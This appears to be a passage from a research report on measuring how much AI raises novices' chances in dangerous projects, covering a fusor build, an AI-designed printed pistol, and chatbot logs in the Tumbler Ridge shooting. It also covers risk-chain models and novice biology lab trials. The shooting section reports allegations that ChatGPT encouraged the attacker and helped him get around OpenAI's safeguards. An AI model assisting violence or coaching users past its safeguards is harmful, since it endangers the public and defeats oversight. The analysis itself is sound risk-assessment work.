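To measure the uplift in Nazoordeen's case, we would have to know what he would have done that summer without Claude. He might have sent more emails to hobbyists and finished in six weeks, in which case Claude saved him two weeks. He might have given up over the leaks, in which case he needed Claude to succeed. Or he might never have started, since he had allowed himself only a week.

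Fusors use dangerous voltages, and Nazoordeen could have died. Hobbyists had warned him that the project could kill him, but by his own account this only made him more excited. He told Orwig that he would ask Claude whether to try something dumb and Claude would tell him "absolutely not." If he was going to ignore the hobbyists, Claude's most valuable contribution was to stop him from electrocuting himself. David Hahn would have benefited from similar advice when he worked in his potting shed. Safety advice also counts toward uplift in dangerous projects, because an attacker who avoids poisoning himself gets further.

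All of these alternatives are consistent with everything the reporters saw. Nazoordeen can describe what he asked and what he did, but he knows no better than anyone else how the summer would have gone without Claude. A complete record of his conversations would show which problems Claude solved and which of its suggestions failed, but not whether a forum member would have solved the same problems a day later.

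Even reporters who check an AI-assisted build carefully can establish only that a person with certain skills and helpers got a certain result while using AI. One solid case would be useful evidence that AI makes a project possible at all if nobody had ever managed the project without AI, but amateurs had been building fusors without it for a quarter of a century.

### A handgun from its maker's own AI

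In October 2026 Cody Wilson, an American gun-rights activist, presented a 3D-printed pistol as "the first AI-made gun." He had produced the first 3D-printed firearm 13 years earlier. The new pistol came from an AI model that his team had trained on a large library of digital gun designs.

A journalist from The Verge watched Wilson test the gun in Austin, Texas. Life.ru's *Американец распечатал на 3D-принтере стреляющий пистолет, созданный нейросетью* (2026), a Russian summary of that account, reports that the gun misfired on the first attempt. After a check, it fired on the second and third, but the last shot went above the target. This evidence is better than the evidence for Nazoordeen's second fusor because an independent witness saw the result and also reported the failure. Three attempts are too few to tell whether the gun is reliable.

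It is less clear how much of the gun AI designed. Wilson's team asked the model for a new design based on an existing one, a human approved the proposal, and the model then helped work out the details. Tom's Hardware's *Gun-rights activist unveils world's first 'AI-made' 3D-printed firearm* cites The Verge as noting that the result closely resembles Wilson's own earlier pistol. So the model started from one human design, drew on a library of others, and had an experienced gunmaker to judge its work. Hawking (2026), in *Notorious 3D-Printed Gun Activist Debuts 'AI That Can Generate Guns'*, reports that a firearms historian consulted by The Verge thought part of the gun looked unfinished for no apparent reason.

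Wilson claims much more for the model than for the gun. He says he made the pistol through ordinary conversation with the model, so anyone else could do the same (Landymore, 2026, *We Regret to Inform You That "GatGPT" Is Exactly What It Sounds Like*). Justin Wagner of Everytown, a gun-safety group, told The Verge that Wilson wants anyone to be able to design and manufacture weapons, "and that's dangerous."

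The demonstration does not support the claim, because Wilson, who had the conversation with the AI model, already had the relevant skills. He could tell a workable proposal from a bad one, knew what to do when the gun misfired, and had made a printed gun long before he had an AI model. This left little room for AI to add to what he could do. The uplift might be much larger for a novice, but no novice took part.

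Even if a novice succeeded with AI help, it would be unclear how much the AI added to what was already available. Wilson's organization became notorious in the 2010s for publishing plans for printable guns, so someone who only wants a gun can copy an existing design. A model that produces original designs is more useful to designers than to such a person. Wilson predicts that AI could greatly speed up the creation of new designs, which would be uplift for people like him.

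| | Nazoordeen's first fusor | Nazoordeen's second fusor | Wilson's pistol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior skill | Some building work, no electronics | One earlier fusor | Long experience with printed guns |
| Human help | Forum, dozens of hobbyists, friends, experts | Two friends, public guides | His team |
| Money | About $2,000 | About $3,000 | Not reported |
| Time | About four weeks | About two days once he had the parts | Not reported |
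| Materials | Mostly bought online, one part hard to find | Cheaper substitutes from public guides | Obtained |
| Result | Plasma, no fusion | Fusion claimed, not confirmed | Fired in two of three attempts, before a journalist |
| Main obstacle | Vacuum leaks | Vacuum chamber | None apparent |

### Chatbots in criminal cases

In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, five of them pupils at the local secondary school. That September, the American magazine Mother Jones published what it said were conversations between the attacker and ChatGPT. The Tyee, a Canadian outlet, later carried Follman's (2026) account, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*.

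Follman's central allegation is that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker and helped solve problems. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) highlights the allegation that ChatGPT helped the attacker avoid OpenAI's safeguards. It also mentions the risk of "another account ban," which implies that OpenAI had banned the attacker before.

The conversations may be authentic, but outsiders can't easily check. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that Mother Jones did not disclose its sources, and refers to a "possible role" for ChatGPT. The Canadian government's statement that the article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI is a request for answers, not a finding. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that the journalist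 was still trying to get answers from the company.

OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the attack. It also faces one from the state of Florida, which alleges that ChatGPT is harmful to children and that people have used it in cases of self-harm and school shootings. Novak (2026) reports in *Florida Man Wants OpenAI to Stop New Models* that in September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who was running for re-election, asked the court to make OpenAI pause the development of new models without proper guardrails. The state's claims are allegations, and a court would have to weigh the evidence before anyone could treat them as fact.

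Even a verdict against OpenAI would not necessarily show much about engineering, because someone can carry out a shooting without building anything. These cases are therefore poor evidence about whether AI helps novices overcome technical obstacles. They are more relevant to motivation, about which the hobbyist cases show little. Nazoordeen needed only a little enthusiasm from Olivia Li to want a fusor.

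Encouragement from a chatbot can increase harm without making anyone more skilled. If 1,000 people attempt something and 5 percent succeed, there are 50 successes. Raising the success rate to 6 percent produces 60, and so does persuading another 200 people to try at the old rate. When researchers measure uplift, they usually measure only the change in the success rate. If they recruit volunteers and assign them a task, they fix the number of people who try, so they can't detect whether a chatbot would lead more people to try.

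Chatbots might also reduce the number of attempts by refusing to help or by persuading an angry person to talk to someone. Such cases would rarely appear in news reports or court records, because a person who decides against an attack has little reason to tell anyone.

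## What a few known successes can prove

One success shows that formal training isn't essential, but the argument that amateurs pose a misuse risk also depends on how often those who try will succeed.

In a hypothetical example, ten amateurs have become famous for building the same device. If 100 people tried, the success rate is 1 in 10, and a determined beginner has a fair chance. If 10,000 people tried, the rate is 1 in 1,000. The newspaper stories about the ten successes would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which rate is correct.

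Even one success could be informative if we knew the number of attempts. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that anyone in a group of 100 would succeed is less than 10 percent, so one success would suggest that the true rate is higher. Among 10,000 people, at least one success is almost certain at that rate or any higher one. Richard Hull's early list of fusor hobbyists is unusually valuable because he included people who were still collecting parts.

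Skeptics have the same problem when they argue from failures, and Aum Shinrikyo was only one group. Even if ten groups tried to make a weapon and all failed, the true success rate could still be 1 in 4, since at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about 6 percent of the time.

### The people missing from the record

Unreported failures make success look more common than it is. Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, encountered this problem when he looked for events to compare with terrorist plots. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a study of 23 sophisticated, high-value heists, only five of which failed. Righetti treats the resulting 78 percent success rate as an upper limit, partly because he suspects that the cases were not a fair sample.

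Publicity also depends on whether the feat is harmless. A teenager with a working fusor wants recognition and has to publish data to get it from other hobbyists, while someone making a poison wants to keep it secret. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is at least 30 times the public figure. Outsiders can't check their estimate, but the public figure could well be too low, because state and local police there don't have to report the ideological plots they stop.

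We can't correct for these gaps just by lowering the estimated success rate, because they don't all bias it in the same direction. Missing failures make the rate look too high, while successes kept secret make it look too low. When the police step in, as they did with Richard Handl, nobody learns how far the person would have got.

The people who succeed are also unlike the people who don't. Suppose that 100 gifted people and 10,000 ordinary people attempt a project without AI, and that half of the gifted people and 1 in 1,000 of the others succeed. Gifted people then account for 50 of the 60 successes. Now suppose that AI raises the two success rates to 60 percent and 1 percent. Ten more gifted people succeed, and so do 90 more ordinary people. Someone who studied only the earlier successes would have looked mostly at the people who needed AI least.

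In this example, anyone judging from the famous cases would overestimate what an ordinary person can do alone and learn little about how much AI could add. But gifted people may instead get more out of a model, because they can tell good advice from bad. If so, most of the new successes would come from people who already had a good chance.

### Multiplying the stages

Since the overall success rate is so hard to observe, risk analysts often estimate it by multiplying the chances of passing each stage, as in the earlier toy calculation with four obstacles. With p₁ for the chance of passing the first stage, p₂ for the chance of passing the second after passing the first, and so on, the chance of finishing is:

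P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In an invented example with four stages, a person has a 0.2 chance of finding and understanding the necessary information, a 0.1 chance of getting the materials, a 0.1 chance of carrying out the work and a 0.5 chance of staying unnoticed. The table shows what happens when AI improves some of these chances.

| Invented scenario | Knowledge | Materials | Execution | Unnoticed | Chance of success |
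|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| AI improves knowledge | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| AI makes knowledge perfect | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| AI improves knowledge and execution | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.012 |

Raising the chance of passing the knowledge stage from 0.2 to 0.8 quadruples the overall chance of success, and perfect knowledge would multiply it by five. In general, improving one stage can multiply the chance of success by at most 1 divided by the current chance of passing that stage. Improving the materials stage could multiply it by up to ten, which is why people who think materials are the bottleneck worry less about chatbots.

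The last row shows why it matters whether AI can help with hands-on work. Without better knowledge, raising execution from 0.1 to 0.3 would add 0.002 to the chance of success. With it, the same improvement adds 0.008. Economists know this effect from Michael Kremer's O-ring model of production, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's summary that one failed step ruins the whole product, and that making any step more reliable increases the value of improving the others. A model that only explains things might therefore look fairly harmless until a later one can also coach someone through the work, and people would then credit the later model with a gain that depended on both.

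### People who pass every stage

Multiplying average rates, as in the table, treats the stages as independent, but persistence, money and talent help at all of them. As an extreme example, suppose that out of 1,000 people, 100 are so persistent that they always acquire the knowledge, the materials and the skill. Another 100 acquire only the knowledge, and the remaining 800 acquire nothing. The averages are the same as before: 0.2 for knowledge, 0.1 for materials and 0.1 for execution. But if half of each group stays unnoticed, 50 of the 1,000 people succeed, a rate of 0.05, which is fifty times what we got by multiplying the averages.

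Now suppose that 600 of the people who got nowhere are given perfect knowledge, which raises the average to 0.8. There are still 50 successes, because none of the 600 can get the materials or do the work. So the same averages are compatible with a fourfold gain from AI and with no gain. If determined people already get through every stage, the danger without AI is greater than the product of the averages suggests, but better information adds less to it.

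Righetti gives the example of a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations. That surgeon is probably a good one, so the eleventh operation is more likely to go well than the average operation. He adjusted his model for this by assuming that people who succeed at the laboratory work would also do better than average at the practical obstacles outside it.

He also tried to estimate how persistent people are. His rough rule is that half drop out each time the required effort doubles, so of those willing to spend a month on a biological weapon, about 8 percent would spend a year. In his survey of specialists and practiced forecasters, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of success at the laboratory work was 0.8 percent after three months and 7 percent after a year. Combined with the survey's estimates of persistence, these figures imply that about 85 percent of successes would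 come from people who kept going for at least six months. To add many successes, an AI model would have to get people through the work in three to six months, before most quit, or stop them from quitting. These estimates are opinions about something nobody has observed, but the pattern is plausible for almost any hard project.

People can also pass a stage badly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) points out that in some of its models an attacker is almost certain to gather some information about a target, but the quality of that information varies a lot and affects everything that follows. A model that records only success or failure leaves out this variation. David Hahn passed the knowledge stage in that he got answers to his questions, but he then spoiled a purification because he had the chemistry wrong. If AI improves the quality of what people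 know, some of the benefit will show up as better execution.

Difficulties like these can produce large errors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports two estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack gets through every phase. Multiplying the probabilities for each phase gave 0.084, while a direct estimate for AI at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was 0.60. The paper leaves the sevenfold difference an open question. Dependence between the phases might explain part of it, since a model good enough for one phase is probably good at the next, but the figures for some phases could also be too low.

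Small errors multiply as well. If the true chance at each of the four stages in the invented example were double the estimate, the result would be 16 times higher. The National Academies made a similar point about the US government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment, whose ranking of 28 biological agents depended on assumptions at each of many steps. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. The chain model is useful for finding which stage two people disagree about, but its final number doesn't deserve much trust.

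### How much time AI can save

AI might also let people finish sooner. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, 300 of which are spent finding information. If AI eliminates all 300, the project takes 700 hours, which is about 1.4 times as fast. Helping people find information can't speed up the project any further, because the other 700 hours of work remain. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If f is the share of the time that a tool can eliminate, the greatest possible speedup is 1/(1 − f).

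*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a real example, in which a factory robot took over part of the work of making electric motors. The robot raised the output of one stage by an estimated 81 to 99 percent, but the output of the whole process rose by only about 5 percent, because that stage had accounted for roughly a tenth of the time needed for each motor.

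The limit applies only to the hours that AI can't reduce, and people may misjudge which hours those are. Some of the 700 hours probably go on repeating work after avoidable mistakes. If good advice saved 200 of them, in addition to the 300 hours of searching, the project would take 500 hours, half the original time. On the other hand, the searching may be hard to remove if it comes in small pieces between stretches of practical work. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a production process in which AI can take over several neighboring steps at once. They find that the gains depend on how the steps suited to AI cluster together, as well as on their number. An amateur who has to return to practical work after every answer has few such clusters.

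Saving time can also lead to more successes, since fewer people give up on a shorter project. If half the people drop out with each doubling of effort, cutting a project from 1,000 hours to 700 would leave about 43 percent more people working at the end. That gain is substantial but much smaller than the fourfold one in the table.

### Many weak actors and a few strong ones

There are far more people with a laptop and a grievance than governments with weapons laboratories. In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), published in Health Security, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson model whether the larger group is also the more dangerous one. In their model, an actor must pass through a chain of steps before a biological event occurs. As *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarizes it, the chain begins with a malicious or merely irresponsible intention and ends with a release.

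The model makes two main assumptions. The first is that an actor's chance of passing each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, so very weak actors nearly always fail, very strong ones nearly always succeed, and the chance climbs steeply in between. The second is that power follows a power law, so there are a great many weak actors and very few strong ones. For an actor of a given power, the steps are independent, but a strong actor has an advantage at all of them, like the persistent people in the earlier example.

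Sandberg and Nelson find that if an event occurs, the perpetrator is likely to be a strong actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps required falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 20% chance of passing each step, and 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance.

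| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes, 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 80 | 7.3 |

Removing a step multiplies the weak actors' expected successes by five and hardly changes the strong actors'. If AI made one of the six steps certain for weak actors, they would have 3.2 expected successes, still fewer than the strong actors' 5.3. If it made two steps certain, they would have 16. An AI model's effect therefore depends on which steps other technology has already made easy, and a small change could matter a lot when the weak actors' expected successes are close to the strong actors'.

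When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors the most. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argues that only well-resourced actors could cause the worst cases, in which a new agent spreads around the world. In his view, one late stage in developing such an agent is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the stages before it, and AI does not make it easier. He presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says found that weak actors as a class pose most of the danger. They say nearly the reverse in their abstract, and a single dominant step fits easily into their model. Montague supports the size of the gap with reasoning about ecosystems rather than measurements, and his argument does not cover smaller attacks with familiar agents.

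Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since complained that AI companies and the people around them focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and too little on states and organized groups. Mauroni quotes their article in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. The hobbyist cases are all about individuals, so they may have encouraged the focus on lone terrorists.

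### More people trying

The success rate is only one part of the risk. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about modeling cyberattacks, multiplies the frequency of attacks by their chance of success and the harm each success causes. It splits frequency into the number of actors and the number of attempts each one makes. AI could increase either. A model that helps with planning might bring in people who would not have known where to start, or let an experienced criminal make five attempts in the time one used to take.

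In the invented example with four stages, 1,000 attempts at a success rate of 0.001 produce one success. If the rate quadruples, there are four successes, and if the number of attempts also doubles, there are eight.

The two increases are likely to come together, because people are more willing to try something they expect to work. Righetti includes this effect in his estimates. He considers a hypothetical AI model that enables another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus in a laboratory and helps with planning an attack. In his central estimate, the number of people able to carry out such a project grows from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. The risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable belong to groups he thinks are less inclined to try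 than trained biologists.

Righetti also assumes that people in those groups become twice as likely to try once AI improves their odds, though he describes motivation as especially hard to estimate. Removing that assumption and recalculating from his rounded figures cuts the increase by a little under half. Even before he accounts for AI, the top of his 90 percent range for the yearly risk is 70 times the bottom.

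People decide whether to attempt something based on how likely they think they are to succeed, and a chatbot can change that belief without changing their actual chances. If a chatbot made a hopeless project look feasible, more people would attempt it but no more would succeed, and some of those attempts would bring people to the attention of the police.

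## Laboratory trials with novices

Luca Righetti's estimates of bioterrorism risk relied on experts' guesses about how often a novice would succeed in the laboratory. In the summer of 2025, he helped measure this in a trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt the main kinds of work needed to make a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best AI models of the time. In February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that five people completed the core tasks without AI and four completed them with it.

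The result surprised many experts but did not end the argument. Rodriguez and colleagues report that some people took it as confirmation that tacit knowledge holds novices back, while others concluded only that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough to help.

### How the trial worked

Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to an internet group and 77 to an AI group. The internet group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions or ask anyone for help. The AI group had the same access, plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that would normally block some of their questions.

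All participants took four hours of training in the use of AI models and could then attend up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. The warm-up task, pipetting, tested how accurately they could handle tiny amounts of liquid. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production, for which the trial used a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. In the fifth task, participants measured an amount of RNA.

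Staff explained the goal of each task but not how to reach it. Participants had to find a procedure, work out what the machines were for, and pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The paper and Active Site's own summary give these success rates:

| Task | Internet group | AI group |
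|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks and slightly worse on cloning. These figures count the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failing any task they had not finished. This is the usual practice, because leaving them out could make the groups less comparable.

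### Too few successes to compare

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had completed all three tasks, that group would have had the higher success rate.

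The trial was small for the effect it had to detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, a gap wide enough to show up clearly with about 75 people in each group. Outside forecasters expected lower rates, but the actual rates were well below even those. A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if the effect is real. Power falls when successes are rare, because a few lucky or unlucky people can swing the result.

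If AI doubled a novice's odds of finishing, the completion rate would rise from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would detect that effect only about 36 percent of the time. If AI tripled the odds, the rate would rise to about 17 percent, and the trial would detect the effect 73 percent of the time. By a standard approximation, a trial would need around 450 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The Active Site trial is therefore fairly good evidence against an enormous effect but very weak evidence against a moderate one.

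The nine people who finished seem to have been unusual. The percentages imply that 14 people in the internet group succeeded at cloning and nine at virus production. If success at the two tasks were independent, fewer than two people on average would have managed both, but five did. In the AI group, about two would have been expected to manage both, and four did. People who were good at one task, or who kept going, tended to pass the next one too. Righetti had included an effect like this in his risk model, and it appears in the trial data, although the numbers are tiny.

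### The pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from stated assumptions and uses the data to calculate how probable each effect size is. They estimate that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

If the model's assumptions are sound, there is a 95 percent probability that the true ratio lies between those two numbers. A confidence interval doesn't strictly allow that reading, because it comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 percent of repeated trials. The two intervals have the same upper limit by coincidence. A ratio below 1 would mean that AI made people less likely to succeed. If 10 in 100 novices can do a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that about 14 would do it with AI, but any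 number from about 7 to 26 is reasonably compatible with the data. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 percent.

That is a sensible summary of the trial, with two reservations. The researchers did this analysis after seeing that the main measure had too few successes, so it deserves less trust than a test planned in advance. The ratio also applies only to single tasks. For the whole core sequence, the model's estimate is slightly lower, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. AI gave no visible advantage at cloning, which most people failed, and this may be why the gains on single tasks did not multiply over the sequence of three.

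The upper limit is probably the most useful part of the estimate. A fourfold gain in laboratory work, like the one Zhang and colleagues found on digital tasks, would be very hard to reconcile with Active Site's results.

### Cell culture

Cell culture is the only task on which AI seems to have made a clear difference. The AI group's lead of 13.5 percentage points falls just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least this large about 6 percent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7 percent with AI and 62.5 percent without, a lead that chance would match or exceed only 2.5 percent of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average, and in fewer attempts. One significant result is weak evidence by itself, since the researchers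 examined several tasks and two sets of participants, but the differences in speed and number of attempts also suggest that AI helped.

Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. They need to keep other organisms out of the cells and recognize by eye whether the cells are healthy. Yet 55 percent of the novices in the internet group succeeded with no mentor and no AI. This supports SecureBio's claim that beginners can pick up basic laboratory skills in weeks, and is evidence against the idea that any task involving tacit knowledge will stop an outsider. It also limited how much AI could add, since even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded, their success rate would have been only about 1.8 times the internet group's.

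### Further along, but not more often finished

Whether people finished a task doesn't show how far they got. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed every step except the final one in cloning. In a statistical model of people's progress, the probability that AI helped was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

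The AI group led at 21 of the 22 steps, but those steps are not independent evidence. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a few keen people who start early can put their group ahead at every later step. Part of the AI group's lead came from having more members start each task. Its members also submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

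Getting people started still matters, especially if many would otherwise give up before they begin. Hudhayfa Nazoordeen's project shows a similar pattern, with Claude helping him understand many documents before the slow work on the leaks. This trial can't show whether another two months would have turned the extra progress into extra successes. Someone stuck at a later step may be close to finishing, or may have reached the part that AI can't help with.

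### How people used the models

The AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60 percent of its members uploaded images for the models to analyze. Even so, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

Over the eight weeks, the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups reported about the same frustration and effort, so the AI group was probably disappointed with the models and not just with how hard the work was.

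People who used the models more did not do noticeably better. Hong and colleagues could test this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. Heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are consistent with both a useful effect and none. The comparison also isn't a fair test of AI, because people decided for themselves how much to use it. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask questions than someone whose cells are fine, and this would hide a real benefit.

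The trial also provides weak evidence about who gains from AI. In the internet group, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The relationship was about as strong in the AI group, though less certain. AI did not clearly help high scorers more than low scorers, or the reverse, but with so few people the trial could easily have missed a modest difference.

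### What the trial left out

Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, because Active Site gave them a fully equipped one and everything the tasks required. The cloning task was simpler than real cloning often is. Participants also completed each task separately and never had to carry one project from beginning to end. Hong and colleagues warn that the results do not show that participants could establish a working laboratory or complete such a project by themselves.

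Because of these omissions, 6 percent is too high an estimate of the share of such novices who could make a virus in eight weeks. The trial doesn't contradict the much lower estimate from Righetti's survey, 0.8 percent after three months, because the survey estimate was for the whole of the laboratory work, while the trial's participants did separate and partly simplified exercises.

In other ways the trial was harder than real life. Participants had at most 156 hours and were not allowed to study or use their models at home. They couldn't write to an expert, as David Hahn did, or post a photograph on a forum. Paid volunteers may also give up on a frustrating task sooner than someone with a cause. On the other hand, participants did not have to deal with the model safety filters that a criminal normally would.

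The omissions have a less clear effect on the estimate of uplift than on the success rates. If AI greatly helps with planning a laboratory, the trial missed some of its effect. But AI might equally be useless for persuading a supplier to ship to a private address, in which case a real project would gain less from it than the separate tasks did.

In reflections published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the trial accepts that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants could use GPT-5 from August 7, which left them about two weeks with it. The trial also covered only one danger, novices learning to do laboratory work. A team of trained biologists might benefit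 much more or much less from the same models.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Ethan Romero-Severson and his colleagues at Los Alamos had tried something similar on a much smaller scale. Ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology attempted a common three-day procedure to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. Anyone who failed could try once more.

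| Outcome | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With groups of five, the ChatGPT group's lead in the first row means little. Suppose that ChatGPT made no difference and that four of the ten people would have finished on the first attempt anyway. Random assignment would then put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about 26 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 50 percent for the second row and 50 percent for the third. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small for statistically significant results, and describe the results only as consistent with uplift.

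Another weakness of the pilot is that an expert offered help when volunteers got stuck, sometimes with writing another prompt. This kept everyone moving, which suited a pilot meant mainly to find out how to run such studies. But it makes the success rates hard to interpret, because some of the apparent help from ChatGPT or the internet came from a biologist. Volunteers also got brief guidance before a second attempt. The second row of the table therefore measures something quite different from the Active Site trial, where novices had no such help.

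The Los Alamos staff's observations are more informative than the counts. While preparing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could watch through a camera and talk, assuming beginners would prefer this to text. People found it distracting and mostly went back to reading. It also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that a confident mistake like this can waste hours of a novice's time at the bench and may lead to unsafe improvisation. A beginner may keep looking for the button because they lack the experience that would let a biologist recognize the error at once.

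Switching to the text-based o1 seemed to solve that problem, but its answers were so detailed that people reported losing time reading them.

Gupta and colleagues list one more small laboratory trial, which Anthropic ran in 2025 with eight people and an unspecified version of its model Claude. It found no evidence of uplift, but with so few people it could hardly have detected any unless nearly everyone with AI had succeeded and nearly everyone without it had failed.

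### Bad advice that looked like bad technique

Molecular cloning was the only task in the Active Site trial on which the AI group did worse. This is puzzling because the task begins with planning, which takes no manual skill and should be what AI models do best in biology. Before going to the bench, participants had to work out on a computer which materials to use and how to combine them.

At first, the original data seemed to show that nearly everyone knew what to do but most people lacked the skill to do it. Of the 60 people in the AI group who had requested materials for the task, Active Site's researchers coded 56 as choosing correctly. Only 12 of those 56, or 21 percent, succeeded.

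In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, but had then used the wrong ones at the bench. They therefore counted what each person had used in their last attempt.

| AI group, cloning task | Original coding | Recount |
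|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose correctly | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | Not part of the coding | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Share of those on the right track who succeeded | 21% | 41% |

By this count, 31 of the 60 novices were attempting something that could not have worked, regardless of their manual skill. The other 29 had a real chance at the hands-on step, and their success rate could be as high as 41 percent. The models had often given wrong advice about the choice, and much of the resulting failure had been mistaken for a lack of manual skill.

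Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often gave incorrect answers for this task, and that the AI group was no better than the internet group at requesting the right materials. The recount shows how large the problem was, which changes the interpretation a good deal. In the original figures, 56 of 60 people had chosen correctly, which would suggest that better advice could hardly help.

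However, the 29 were a selected group. They reached the right approach by asking better questions, checking the answers or knowing more biology to begin with, and people like that are probably better at the bench too. The other 31 might have done much worse than 41 percent even with perfect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues concede that there is no way to know whether those people would have failed at the bench anyway, which is why they write "could be as high as."

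Correct advice might have given the AI group a large lead over the internet group, a small one or none, depending on how well the other 31 could do the lab work. The internet group's success rate was 18 percent. If the 31 had used the right approach and succeeded at the same rate as the 29, the AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12, or 32 percent of its 77 members. If they had succeeded at half that rate, it would have had about 18, or 24 percent. If they had all failed even with the right approach, it would have had no lead.

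Even among the people who had the right plan, only 41 percent carried it out, so lack of skill, or of time to acquire it, was still a serious obstacle. Some of the 17 who failed may have settled on the right approach only near the end of the eight weeks, with little time left to practice. The bad advice would then have contributed to their failure too, by using up weeks they needed.

The two trials fit into the case record as follows.

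| | Active Site trial | Los Alamos pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Prior skill | At most two weeks with the main techniques | No experience of laboratory biology |
| Human help | Safety training, no technical help | An expert helped people who got stuck |
| Money | $1.9 million for the whole trial | Not reported |
| Time | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | About three days per attempt, at most two attempts |
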